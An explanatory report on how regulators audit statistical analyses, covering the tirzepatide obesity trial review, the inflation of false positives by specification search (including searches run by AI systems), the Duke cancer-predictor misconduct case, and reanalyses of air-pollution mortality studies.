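# Auditing AI-Produced Statistical Analyses in Drug and Environmental Regulation

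## How regulators check a statistical analysis, and what changes when AI searches for the model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judge whether a company should be allowed to sell a drug largely from statistical analyses that other people carried out. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also relies largely on such analyses when it limits how much of a pollutant the air may contain. Auditing an analysis means checking, from outside, how the analysts got from the data to the number they report.

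Agencies have checked statistical analyses for decades, under rules written for a human statistician who has time to try only a handful of models. AI systems can now write analysis code, run it, read the result and try again hundreds or thousands of times, then hand over the version that scores best. The agency receives one program and one result. Whether the old rules still protect its decision depends on which failures they can catch, which is easiest to see in a real submission.

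### One drug trial, from protocol to review

In November 2022 Eli Lilly began submitting an application to sell tirzepatide, already on the market for type 2 diabetes, as a treatment for obesity. Lilly was the sponsor, meaning the company or body that submits a product and its data to a regulator. The FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (2023) describes how the agency's statisticians reviewed the application.

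The larger of Lilly's two trials, SURMOUNT-1, randomly assigned 2,539 adults at 118 sites in nine countries to weekly injections of placebo or tirzepatide at 5, 10 or 15 mg. An outcome, which regulators often call an "endpoint", is what a trial measures to judge the drug. SURMOUNT-1's two main outcomes were the percentage change in body weight after 72 weeks and the share of people who lost at least 5% of their weight.

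Besides naming an outcome, a trial must specify how its estimate accounts for people who stop taking the drug. A tirzepatide trial could estimate the drug's effect in people who stay on it for 72 weeks, or in everyone who starts it, including those who stop in week ten. An estimand is an exact statement of the quantity a trial sets out to estimate, including how to treat events such as stopping the drug. The standard text on estimands is *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines that drug regulators in many countries share. Lilly's estimand covered everyone who had received at least one dose, whether or not they continued taking the drug.

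That choice meant Lilly had to fill in missing weights. At week 72, weights were missing for 21.6% of the placebo group and 9.4% of the 15 mg group. When a weight was missing because of a pandemic or natural disaster, Lilly filled it in with plausible values drawn from everyone measured in the same group. For all other missing weights, it used data from "retrieved dropouts", people who had stopped the injections early but still came back to be weighed. In the placebo group, data from 33 retrieved dropouts were used to fill in weights for 133 people. Lilly repeated this process 100 times, pooled the results, and compared the groups with a model that adjusted for starting weight, sex, country and prediabetes.

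A competent statistician could have made several of these decisions differently. An analysis path is the full set of choices that turns a dataset into a reported result: outcome, exclusions, covariates, model, and method of inference. Covariates are extra characteristics, such as sex or starting weight, that a model adjusts for. Sponsors fix the path in advance in a statistical analysis plan. In its good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), ICH tells sponsors to write this plan and to define beforehand which participants an analysis may leave out. ICH also tells them to read these rules together with an older guideline on trial statistics, known in the US as FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*.

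In a blinded trial, "beforehand" means before unblinding, when the sponsor learns who received the drug and who received the placebo. Until then, a statistician can inspect the participants' weights, look for errors and argue about how to handle missing values, but cannot compare the groups. In SURMOUNT-1, Lilly's staff, the investigators and the participants all stayed blind until the end of the study, while an outside committee looked at unblinded safety data. ICH asks for a description of who learned the assignments, when and why. After unblinding, it allows departures from the plan only in exceptional circumstances, and the sponsor must justify them and list them in the trial report.

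People on 15 mg lost 20.9% of their weight on average and people on placebo lost 3.1%, a difference of 17.8 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) defines a p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is under 5%. That threshold is meant to cap the false positive rate (or type I error rate), which is how often a procedure indicates an effect when there is none. At 5%, one ineffective drug in 20 will look different from placebo by luck, provided the assumptions behind the test hold.

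Lilly also had a dozen key secondary outcomes, from waist size to blood pressure. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, so Lilly set a testing sequence in advance that held the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Lilly sent the FDA its protocol (the document that sets out how a trial will run), the analysis plan, the study report, the datasets and the programs. The FDA statistician reproduced the main analyses and the important secondary ones, and ran additional analyses. Lilly had also planned sensitivity analyses, which repeat the comparison under different assumptions. One shifted the values filled in for missing data by up to 30 percentage points in either direction, and the conclusion did not change. The reviewer found no major statistical problem.

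### An environmental estimate has no unblinding

Suppose the EPA wants to know how much a given rise in fine-particle pollution adds to the yearly risk of death. It cannot randomly assign people to breathe polluted air, so it has to use observational data, meaning records of what happened to people whose exposure no researcher controlled. Most of those records, such as death certificates, air monitor readings, and a health survey designed for another purpose, existed before anyone asked the question.

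Analysts use these to estimate each person's exposure, and they decide which years of exposure to count. They adjust for smoking, income and other factors that differ between more and less polluted places, then choose a curve that relates exposure to risk and use it to estimate the added risk. The agency then reviews the studies, gives some more weight than others, and uses the estimate to set a limit or calculate costs and benefits.

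In an observational study of exposure and mortality, an estimand and a false positive rate mean the same as in a trial, but the analyst is not blinded. The file already contains the deaths and exposures when the analyst opens it, so an early date on the analysis plan does not prove that its author wrote it before looking at the data.

The FDA faces the same difficulty when a sponsor relies on insurance claims or electronic health records, and its approach gives some idea of how far documentation can replace blinding. In its August 2023 guidance on such data, the FDA writes that it must be confident that nobody selected the data source or the analyses "to favor a certain conclusion". Sponsors should share the protocol and analysis plan before they run the analyses. They may first check whether a database is large and complete enough for the question, as long as they do not compare outcomes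 between treatments. They should also keep an audit trail of who opened the data and which analyses they performed.

This advice is not legally binding, and it concerns drugs. An environmental estimate may rest on 20 years of papers by university researchers, for which nobody kept such a trail.

### What the three safeguards catch

Three requirements do most of the work in both settings, though drug regulators apply them far more strictly.

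Validation is evidence that software or a model does what it should in its intended use. It catches errors such as a program that swaps two treatment groups or a data-entry system that drops a decimal. ICH wants sponsors to validate the tools that capture trial data before using them, and to document quality control of the statistical programming. Inspectors can ask to see the results. Gamble (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, says these records should be good enough for someone else to reconstruct the statistician's part of the trial. But validation doesn't show whether the analyst picked the right tool, or picked it for the right reason, because a validated program will run every regression correctly even if the analyst tries twenty before choosing one.

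Prespecification means fixing the analysis in writing before anyone can see its results. It guards against choosing an analysis because of its result, which the FDA has often seen sponsors do. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, quotes the agency's description of sponsors who unblinded a failed trial and then changed outcomes or analyses until something positive turned up. The changes were "usually plausible on their face", so a reviewer who sees only the final version has trouble objecting.

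A more detailed plan gives more protection. Lilly filled its gaps by a form of multiple imputation, but that term covers many procedures, so a sponsor who writes only "multiple imputation" in the plan can still try several before choosing one. Lilly's rule specified whose values would fill which gaps.

Computational reproducibility means that the same data and code give the same numbers when someone else runs them. Checking it catches typing errors, tables made from an outdated dataset, unrecorded manual steps, and fabricated results. It does not catch a bad model, as a small example from the tirzepatide file shows. A separate group of FDA statisticians examined the blood test for antibodies against the drug and objected that Lilly had ignored the correlation between different laboratory analysts' readings of the same sample. Using a model that separated the variation between samples from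 the variation between analysts, they calculated a cut-off of 22.7% for one stage of the test. Lilly's own figure was 28.8% from the obesity trial and 30.4% from the earlier diabetes work, and it proposed to reuse the latter. Rerunning Lilly's code would only have reproduced Lilly's cut-offs. The reviewers found the discrepancy because they had the raw readings and fitted a different model to them.

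None of these safeguards requires analysts to disclose what else they tried. ICH has sponsors keep the programming records that relate to output "contained or used in reports of the trial results". A sponsor could comply and still keep no record of 50 analyses that never reached a report. This matters a great deal when analysts can see the outcomes from the start, but hardly at all in a properly blinded trial with a detailed plan. In such a trial, analysts cannot choose an analysis based on the treatment effect before unblinding, because they cannot see it, and by the time they can, the analysis is already specified.

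### Twenty tests, or one

Specification search means trying many analyses on the same data and choosing among them after seeing the results. A short calculation shows how this affects the false positive rate.

Take 20 tests of a drug that does nothing, each at the 5% level and each independent of the others. A single test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. All 20 do so with probability 0.95^20, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

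1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An analyst who runs all 20 tests and reports the best one has a false positive rate of 64%, even if every p-value is computed correctly. The FDA guidance on multiple endpoints gives lower rates, such as about 22% for ten independent outcomes, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, at 2.5% per test. On that basis, the rate for 20 tests is about 40%.

A stricter threshold gives limited protection when the search is large. With 1,000 independent tests of a useless drug, the chance that the best p-value falls below 0.001 is 63%. The tirzepatide review reports its main results as "below 0.001", which is strong evidence because Lilly had fixed the tests in advance, but the same result would be almost no evidence if it were the best of 1,000 attempts.

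Real analysis paths are not independent, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Dropping one covariate from a regression usually changes the answer only a little, because the two versions use the same patients and nearly the same formula. A false positive in one therefore makes a false positive in the other more likely. At the extreme, 20 copies of one test give identical answers, and the rate stays at 5%. For cases in between, if we assume that the test statistics follow a normal distribution and that every pair has the same correlation, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests is about 42% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 15% at 0.9, which is still three times the nominal 5%.

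The false positive rate depends on how closely the analysis paths resemble each other as well as how many there are, and their resemblance is rarely easy to work out. The alternative is to measure the rate with many null runs. Each run applies the whole analysis procedure, including the selection step, to data from which any real effect has been removed. The fraction of runs that still find an effect estimates the false positive rate.

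An analyst can do the same damage without running 20 tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish "fishing", where a researcher performs many tests and reports the best, from the more innocent practice of choosing one test after seeing the data. Let *y* be the data and φ the analyst's choices about exclusions, covariates and so on. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test is T(*y*; φ) and its p-value means what it should. If the analyst makes sensible choices after looking at the data, the test is T(*y*; φ(*y*)). The analyst still runs only one test, but different data could have led to a different test, so the p-value no longer means what it should.

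In the simplest case, a drug works in neither of two groups, say men and women. The analyst looks at the averages, sees a larger apparent effect in the men, thinks of a biological reason for it, and tests only the men. Had the apparent effect been larger in the women, the analyst would have found a reason to test them instead. Although the analyst runs only one test at the 5% level, the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, the same as if the analyst had run both tests and kept the better result. With 20 groups, the rate is 64%.

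Gelman and Loken argue that judging a p-value requires considering what the researchers would have done with different data, because a p-value is itself a statement about results that did not occur. They concede that this is odd, and it may seem unfair to the researchers. One of their examples is a study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the effect was not significant on the questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study. It became significant after the researchers dropped two questions they judged unreliable in the US. Dropping them may well have been right, but the decision depended on the data.

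They add that the problem shrinks when real effects and samples are large and measurement error is small. Tirzepatide meets these conditions, and it is hard to think of a defensible analysis path that would make a difference of 17.8 points disappear. But many environmental studies estimate a rise in risk of a few per cent from data in which exposure is known only roughly, and the choice of analysis path can change the result.

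There is no agreed solution to this problem. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) compares a stricter significance threshold, preregistration (prespecification on a public register), sensitivity analyses, and abandoning this style of hypothesis testing. Drug regulators rely mainly on prespecification, backed by adjusted thresholds and sensitivity analyses.

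### AI as instrument, as programmer and as searcher

"The sponsor used AI in the analysis" can describe three quite different situations, and they call for different checks.

AI can be a measuring instrument inside a study. A model reads a scan or grades a liver biopsy, and its output enters the dataset as a number, like a blood-pressure reading. The model may measure badly, or worse in one group of patients than in another. Validation is a good way to check for this if it meets two conditions. First, the model must be locked, meaning the developer freezes its code and parameters before it is tested on the validation data. Second, the validation must match the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering the regulatory question. A biopsy grader that is good enough to screen patients for entry to a trial may not be good enough to supply the main outcome.

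When given a statistical analysis plan and a dataset, AI can also write the program that carries out the plan. The program is correct if it does what the plan specifies. If the plan is detailed enough, two correct programs will produce the same table, so a second programmer, human or AI, can work from the same plan and compare results. Computational reproducibility and ordinary quality control therefore provide much of the checking such a program needs.

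The hardest case to check is when AI searches for the model. An optimising AI system proposes analyses or models, scores them, and keeps changing them to raise the score. A second programmer has no plan to follow, because the system's job is to find out what the plan should have been. The scale of the search is also new. Three candidate outcomes, four exclusion rules, five optional covariates, three types of model and two methods of inference already make 2,304 analysis paths. At an hour each, one statistician would need more than a working year to run them all, while a program needs only computing time. Researchers have begun giving one dataset to many AI analysts to measure how much such choices change the result.

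The same problem arises when a system scores models by how well they fit rather than by p-value. The model it selects will still fit chance patterns in its dataset, and the usual formulas for p-values and confidence intervals assume that nobody used the same data to choose the model. This can happen without anyone intending a favourable result, because an instruction to "find the best model" is enough to cause it.

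The final product of such a search can pass every check described so far. The software can be validated, and the code can reproduce the numbers exactly. If the data existed before the study began, there may also be a detailed analysis plan that was written after the search finished.

Searching for a model is legitimate, and most good prediction models come from some kind of search. The problem is judging the chosen model on the same data used to select it. An old remedy is to keep some data out of the search (a holdout), freeze the chosen model, and test it once on the holdout. A new randomised trial is a better test, when one is possible. In practice, a coding assistant that is following a plan can also start to search, perhaps without anyone noticing, if it gets an error message and switches to a different model because that one runs.

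An agency's options for dealing with a search depend on the audit evidence, meaning whatever lets an outsider check how someone reached a result. For SURMOUNT-1, that evidence was the analysis plan, the account of who stayed blind and until when, the datasets and the programs. For a search, it must also include the discarded analysis paths. A search log is a complete, time-stamped record of every path that was run. With a log, a reviewer can at least see whether the reported model was the first attempt or the nine-hundredth, and how much the answer changed during the search.

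If an analyst glanced at the averages and then tested only the men, a log would show only one test. An auditor can't check what a human analyst would have done with other data, but can partly check this for an AI system. If the sponsor has preserved the exact version, instructions and tools, the auditor can shuffle the treatment labels in a trial dataset, rerun the system a few hundred times, and count how often it reports an effect. This is harder with observational data, because shuffling people's exposure to pollution also breaks its link with income and smoking, which a fair null run has to keep. In either setting, the procedure also includes the people who wrote the instructions, looked at early output and decided when to stop. A rerun leaves out what they did unless someone recorded it.

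## The Duke University cancer predictors

Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at Duke University ran three trials in which statistical models guided the choice of patients' chemotherapy. The models predicted a tumour's response to a drug from the activity of its genes, and nobody outside the research group could trace how they had been made. People built these models without any AI search, but the outsiders who tried to check them had roughly what an agency has when a sponsor submits only the best model from an AI search. They had a finished model with impressive results and no record of how it was developed.

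### Choosing a drug from cell lines

About 70% of patients with ovarian cancer respond to the standard first treatment, so a test that identified the other 30% in advance would be useful. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict response to seven common cancer drugs. They started from the NCI-60, a panel of human tumour cell lines from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). The NCI publishes how strongly each drug slows the growth of each line.

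For a given drug, the group chose the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines. It then used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find the genes that differed most between the two sets. A model fitted to those genes used a patient's tumour profile to class the tumour as likely or unlikely to respond. In 2007, one paper added models for the drugs cisplatin and pemetrexed, and another suggested that such predictions might have raised the response rate in a breast cancer trial from 44% to 70%.

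### Working backwards from the figures

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, examined the method because colleagues wanted to use it. The cell-line data were public, and Duke had posted its model-fitting program, but there was no script showing which cell lines had gone into the program or how the group had labelled them. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how they inferred the missing steps from the raw data and the published figures, an approach they call "forensic bioinformatics".

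Duke's cisplatin model, built from a different public panel with 30 cell lines, shows how this worked. The paper listed 45 genes and printed a heatmap (a coloured grid of each gene's activity in each line) for nine resistant and six sensitive lines, which it did not name. If the listed genes separated the two groups, the grid should have split into clear blocks, but it did not when Baggerly and Coombes drew it for all 30 lines. They had already found Duke gene lists that were off by one row, so they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, and the blocks appeared.

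Baggerly and Coombes still had to work out which 15 lines Duke had used. The blocks suggested ten resistant lines and seven sensitive ones. When they ran Duke's program on that guess, 30 of the genes it selected were on the shifted list. They then tried all 60 ways of changing the status of a single line, kept the change that gave the most matches, and repeated the process. After two changes, 41 of the selected genes were on the list, and the program's heatmap matched the published one exactly.

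Four entries on the gene list remained unexplained. Two of them were not on the microarray used to measure these cell lines. All four were for DNA-repair genes, and the Duke paper had singled them out as biological evidence that the model made sense.

The sensitive and resistant labels for doxorubicin were reversed, so a model trained on them would recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely to help. Duke's test data contained 99 resistant patients and 23 sensitive ones, while the leukaemia data that Duke cited as its source had 28 resistant and 94 sensitive. Duke's file also held the training data, in unnamed columns. Baggerly and Coombes identified all 22 cell lines by matching 8,958 rows of numbers against the public data. Those labelled "sensitive" included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

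Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once labeled sensitive and three times labeled resistant. The Duke group issued a correction in 2008 and replaced the file, but the new file still listed six samples as both sensitive and resistant.

Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source. These clerical errors had hidden the fact that the method did not work. When Baggerly and Coombes followed it without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

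They do not say how many hours this took, only that such reconstructions are "time-consuming". They began writing to the Duke group in November 2006 and published the full analysis in September 2009. In between, *Nature Medicine* printed a letter from them and a reply from Potti and Nevins, who called their own approach "reproducible and robust". Three journals each rejected a later letter.

### Three trials, stopped twice

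Duke had meanwhile begun treating patients in three trials that used the models. One used the cisplatin model to choose between two drug combinations for advanced lung cancer. Another used models to decide whether patients with early lung cancer should receive pemetrexed or vinorelbine alongside cisplatin. The third used the doxorubicin and docetaxel models in breast cancer. The trials were meant to enrol 467 patients and had enrolled 127 by July 2010.

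The fullest account is *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the NCI requested from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, after the affair. Duke's cancer centre reviewed the trial protocols for scientific merit, but apparently relied on the journals' decisions to publish the underlying papers. The pemetrexed model, whose published version had its labels reversed, guided treatment from October 2007. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti told the NCI that using it to sort patients was probably "a little bit premature".

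In September 2009 the NCI was reviewing a proposal for another trial with the Duke models and noticed that the descriptions of the models did not match the published papers. It contacted Duke, which suspended all three trials in October and hired two outside statisticians. They judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find the methods described in enough detail to repeat the papers' results. Baggerly had sent Duke a report showing that every validation sample in some newly posted data was mislabelled. Duke's leaders withheld it from the reviewers at Nevins's request, fearing it might "bias" them. The trials restarted early in 2010. According to the Institute of Medicine, a thorough review would probably have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and an agency might face a similar amount for each undocumented model it had to review.

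The NCI then asked Potti for the data and code behind the cisplatin model. Lisa McShane, an NCI statistician, could not reproduce the published results, as the Institute of Medicine's *Summary of comments of Dr. Lisa McShane* recounts. For one set of ovarian cancer cell lines, the published analysis and the new one both gave p-values below 0.001, but the lines' measured sensitivity to cisplatin differed between the two. Revising the model should not change those measurements.

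William Barry, a Duke statistician, later found the original laboratory measurements, which differed from the file Potti had given the NCI. When Barry used the original measurements, the association between prediction and response disappeared. Anyone could have reproduced that association by running the supplied code on Potti's file. Rerunning an analysis therefore does not protect against false data unless someone also traces the data to their source.

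Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010, after a trade newsletter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar and after 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the models. It ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, and the retractions began during the same period. In *Retraction*, Salter, Acharya and colleagues (2011) withdrew a related paper and explained that two of the original models failed once the response labels were correct.

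The US Department of Health and Human Services eventually concluded in its *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had altered datasets to make predictors look more accurate, and it listed nine retracted papers. In a breast cancer dataset, he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients. The Institute of Medicine had reported that 12 changes went in each direction, so the totals matched the original and a simple count would have missed them. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to work under supervision if he returned to federally funded health research within five years.

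### What the FDA held about the tests

The FDA regards a gene-based model that guides treatment as a medical device. If using the model in a study poses a significant risk to patients, the investigators need the agency's permission first, usually through an investigational device exemption. Duke's ethics committee had decided that its investigators did not need permission, because it did not think the FDA counted computational models as devices and because every patient would get a standard treatment either way.

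Goldberg and Baggerly (2012), who examined documents released by the FDA, explain the flaw in the argument about standard treatment. Two drugs that each work for half of all patients may work for different patients. If a good model can raise a patient's odds from 50:50 to 75:25, one with reversed labels can lower them to 25:75.

An outside ethics board considered the model in the advanced lung cancer trial a significant risk, and in August 2009 Potti asked the FDA for its view. The agency replied on 7 October, the day after Duke suspended that trial. It agreed about the risk, questioned whether the test had been sufficiently validated, and said that the trial needed FDA approval. Potti wrote a response in December that addressed only some of these points. The FDA has no record of receiving it. Duke's ethics committee believed he had sent it, took the agency's silence as good news and let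 enrolment resume.

Accounts of the October letter differ. The Institute of Medicine describes it as requiring device exemptions for all three trials. Goldberg and Baggerly report that it concerned one trial and called for an investigational new drug application, because the FDA's drug centre would take the lead. Their account is closer to the letter, and the FDA would have had similar questions about the model under either route. The FDA inspected Duke in early 2011 and imposed no sanctions. The Institute of Medicine thinks that if Duke had applied at the start, the agency would probably have asked for validation data and a locked procedure, and found some of the problems before any patient enrolled.

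### Locking the model

The Institute of Medicine's 2012 recommendations cover "omics" tests, which use large sets of biological measurements such as gene activity. These datasets usually contain far more measurements than patients, so a model can easily overfit, meaning it captures chance patterns in the samples used to build it and then fails on others. The recommendations, which have no legal force, set out what developers should do before a test influences anyone's treatment.

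Developers should first write down the whole procedure, from processing the raw data to the final prediction, and lock it. The locked procedure must include the cut-off that separates predicted responders from the rest. The cut-offs in Duke's 2006 paper differed between breast and ovarian tumours, so the results could not have come from a test of one locked model.

The developers should then confirm the locked model on samples not used to build it. Where feasible, they should make the predictions before seeing those patients' outcomes. They should also deposit the data in an independently managed database and make the code available. For a commercial test, they may instead submit the code to the FDA when seeking approval, or describe it in a publication.

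After that, a certified clinical laboratory validates the complete test. The Institute of Medicine draws a "bright line" before any trial that evaluates the test in patients. If the developers change the test after that point, they must return to the validation stage and get approval from an ethics committee, and they may need to consult the FDA.

These steps would have made much of Baggerly and Coombes's detective work unnecessary. A script would have shown which cell lines were used and how they were labeled, and anyone could have compared its gene list with the published one. Falsified data are harder to catch, but a checker can compare them with an independent copy.

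### What happened before the lock

Locking a model prevents later changes to it but does not show how many other models the developers tried first. Both points matter in the case of another Duke model, the Lung Metagene Score, which was supposed to predict which patients with early lung cancer would relapse. In a test that McShane described to the Institute of Medicine, the NCI sent Potti gene data from about 150 patients, kept their outcomes secret, and asked for predictions.

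The patients Potti had classed as low-risk fared worse than those he had classed as high-risk. Once the Duke group knew this, the test was no longer blind, since reversing most of the predictions would improve the result. The NCI nevertheless let Potti try several reanalyses, and eventually one looked promising. The group explained that it had adjusted the gene data separately for each laboratory, and insisted that the model had not changed.

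McShane's colleagues noticed that about 70% of the predictions had flipped among the roughly 100 patients who were new to the Duke group, but only 20–30% among the 50 or so whose data the group had already used in a paper. The NCI had no locked copy of the model, so it could not run the predictions itself to check whether anything had changed. It therefore approved a trial in which the score could not affect anyone's treatment.

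Even if Duke had properly locked the version from the last reanalysis, the favourable result would still have been the best of several attempts on the same patients. Each extra attempt raises the false positive rate, as it does with repeated tests of a useless drug, whether or not each model is locked before its test.

Like any holdout, the confirmation samples provide the protection only if the developers use them once. The Institute of Medicine's criteria come close to requiring this. They call for independent samples but do not explicitly limit how many candidates developers may test on them or call for developers to report the ones that failed.

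Selection can also affect which samples enter the analysis. Error Statistics' *Findings of the Office of Research Misconduct* (2015) quotes a whistleblower's allegation that the Duke analysis included only the samples that fitted the model best in cross-validation. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, so discarding the samples it predicts badly will make almost any model look accurate. Duke officials maintained that they had received no whistleblower reports, but The Cancer Letter (2014) published a medical student's memo, "Research Concerns", written more than two years before the scandal peaked in 2010. If the allegation is right, a locked model and working code would have reproduced the inflated accuracy on the remaining samples. To find the excluded samples, a reviewer would need the original data and a record of each exclusion, which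 a search log could provide.

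## Two reanalyses of air-pollution studies and the disclosure rules that followed

In the Duke case, outsiders needed the original data to find errors that rerunning the code would only have repeated. Environmental agencies often cannot publish the original data because it consists of private health records. A dispute in the 1990s over one air-pollution study led to a workaround in which an independent body examined the records and checked the analysis on behalf of outsiders.

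### Checking a study whose records nobody could publish

Beginning in the 1970s, researchers in the Harvard Six Cities study followed more than 8,000 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years and recorded who died. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest, after adjusting for age, sex, smoking, occupation and other factors. They attributed the difference mainly to fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5). In 1997 the EPA relied on this and many other studies when it set its first limits on PM2.5.

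Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) recounts the dispute. James Ware, a biostatistician on the study and acting dean at the time, later said that nobody on the team had liked the idea of a hostile group combing through its data either.

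Readers could still have identified participants after their names were deleted. The National Academies' *The Scientific Process and the Universe of Data* describes how the investigators tried to reduce the records to what another scientist would need to repeat the main analysis. They had to keep each person's age, sex, and date and place of death. Using these details for one man, Dockery searched online newspaper obituaries for that city and day and quickly identified him. To get death certificates, the investigators had also promised state authorities that only research staff would see the records.

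In February 1997 the EPA urged Harvard to release the data. As a compromise, Harvard gave its records to the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit research body that the EPA and the car industry fund jointly. The critics never received the records. HEI held an open international competition to choose a reanalysis team and appointed a separate committee to review the team's work.

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues published the team's report, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*, in 2000. In the first of its two parts, an audit, the team compared about 250 questionnaires and a similar number of death certificates with the file that Harvard had analysed. They found two discrepancies in the date of death, two in the cause of death, 14 in the answers about dust at work and 15 in the answers about fumes at work.

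The audit also found a programming error that ended follow-up too early for some participants in five of the six cities, losing about 1% of the total observation time. Correcting it added 14 deaths to the data but made no important difference to the results. The team reproduced nearly all of the original numbers, including the 26%.

In the second part, the team tried a wide range of alternatives to the original analysis, which used a Cox proportional hazards model. That model assumes that pollution multiplies a person's risk of dying by the same factor throughout the study. The team added questionnaire items that the 1993 paper had left out, let smoking and body mass index change over time, adjusted in detail for how dirty people's jobs were, and accounted for people moving house. It also replaced the straight line relating pollution to risk with flexible curves, a choice that matters a great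 deal in setting limits for chemicals.

The estimated effect of fine particles on mortality changed little across these models. The curves bent somewhat at low and high concentrations of sulfate, another pollutant in the study. The effect of pollution was weaker in people with more education.

The 1993 paper had no search log. But if its authors had tried many models and published the most alarming result, most of the reanalysis team's alternative models should have given clearly smaller estimates, and they did not. A broad reanalysis by people with no stake in the answer can therefore make up for part of a missing log, but not all of it, because every model here compared the same six cities. If Steubenville and Portage differed in some way that the questionnaires missed, all the estimates would be wrong.

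Reanalyzing the two studies took three years. An agency could spend that much time on a study that supports a national air-quality limit, but not on every analysis it receives.

### A fit that stopped too early

The second reanalysis covered the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, which examined whether more people die just after pollution rises. It compared daily deaths in the 90 largest US cities with daily levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across.

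Deaths also rise and fall with the seasons and the weather, and so does pollution. To separate these influences, the researchers used a generalized additive model (GAM), which lets the data determine the shape of each curve. For one city, a simplified version is

log(expected deaths on day *t*) = α + β × PM10 on day *t* + *s*₁(temperature) + *s*₂(date) + day-of-week effect.

The number of interest is β, the effect of pollution. The curves *s*₁ and *s*₂ account for the effects of weather and season.

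No formula gives β directly when a model has two such curves, so the software approaches it in repeated passes, a method called backfitting. It starts with β at zero and both curves flat. In each pass it first estimates β from whatever the current curves leave unexplained, then re-estimates each curve from whatever pollution and the other curve leave unexplained. In the first pass the curves are still flat, so the software attributes to pollution any seasonal rise in deaths that coincides with it. Later passes gradually attribute more of that rise to the season. The software stops when a pass changes the fit by less than a set tolerance, or after a maximum number of passes.

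Stopping early can leave the estimate of pollution's effect too high, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, in standardised units, the true weights on deaths are 0.5 for pollution and 5 for season, the correlation between pollution and season is 0.6, and there is no random noise. Starting from zero, the first six estimates of pollution's weight are 3.50, 1.58, 0.89, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.52. After *k* passes, the estimate exceeds the true weight by 5 × 0.6^(2*k*−1).

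If the software stops after the fourth pass, it overestimates the effect of pollution by 28%. By then the model explains all but about 0.04% of the variation in deaths, so more passes would barely improve the fit, and a stopping rule based on fit could end the run too early. An AI system that searched for the best-fitting model would have the same problem.

*On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (Dominici, McDermott and colleagues, 2002) traced this problem to the GAM routine in S-Plus, a statistics package most researchers in the field used. By default, the routine in S-Plus 3.4 stopped at a tolerance of 0.001 or after ten passes. These settings can be too loose when the effect is small and the model has at least two smooth curves, and studies of daily deaths usually meet both conditions.

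To measure the error, Dominici and her colleagues created 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths for Pittsburgh in which each 10 µg/m³ of PM10 raised deaths by 0.51%. With the default settings, S-Plus overestimated this effect by 36% on average, or by 42% with another common type of smooth curve. Setting the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁵ and allowing 1,000 passes cut the two errors to 7% and 18%. A generalized linear model (GLM), whose curves have a fixed form and need no backfitting, had errors of 2% and 9%. The default settings distorted the estimates most when the true effect was small or when pollution closely followed season and weather.

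They also reanalysed the real data from the 90 cities:

| Method | Rise in deaths per 10 µg/m³ of PM10 | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GAM, default settings (as published) | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| GAM, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| GLM | 0.21% | 0.06 |
| GLM, less flexible curve for season | 0.31% | 0.05 |

Changing only the settings reduced the estimate by a third, and changing both the settings and the method reduced it by nearly half. The last two rows differ only in how closely the model tracks the seasons, which is a matter of judgement. That choice moved the estimate by 0.10 points, compared with 0.14 points for the software error.

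The standard errors had a separate fault. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples. When pollution and season move together, the data contain less separate information about pollution, so the standard error should be larger. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.6 between them makes it 25% larger. The S-Plus routine calculated standard errors with a shortcut that missed part of this overlap when the relationship was curved. Krewski, who had led the Six Cities reanalysis, described this fault with two colleagues at about the same time. Stricter settings did not correct it, because the shortcut did not depend on the number of passes.

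The published estimate was therefore too high and looked more precise than it was. It was about eight standard errors above zero, compared with three and a half for the GLM estimate. Every version still gave strong evidence of a short-term rise in deaths with pollution, and Dominici and her colleagues pointed out that studies of long-term exposure, such as Six Cities, find much larger effects.

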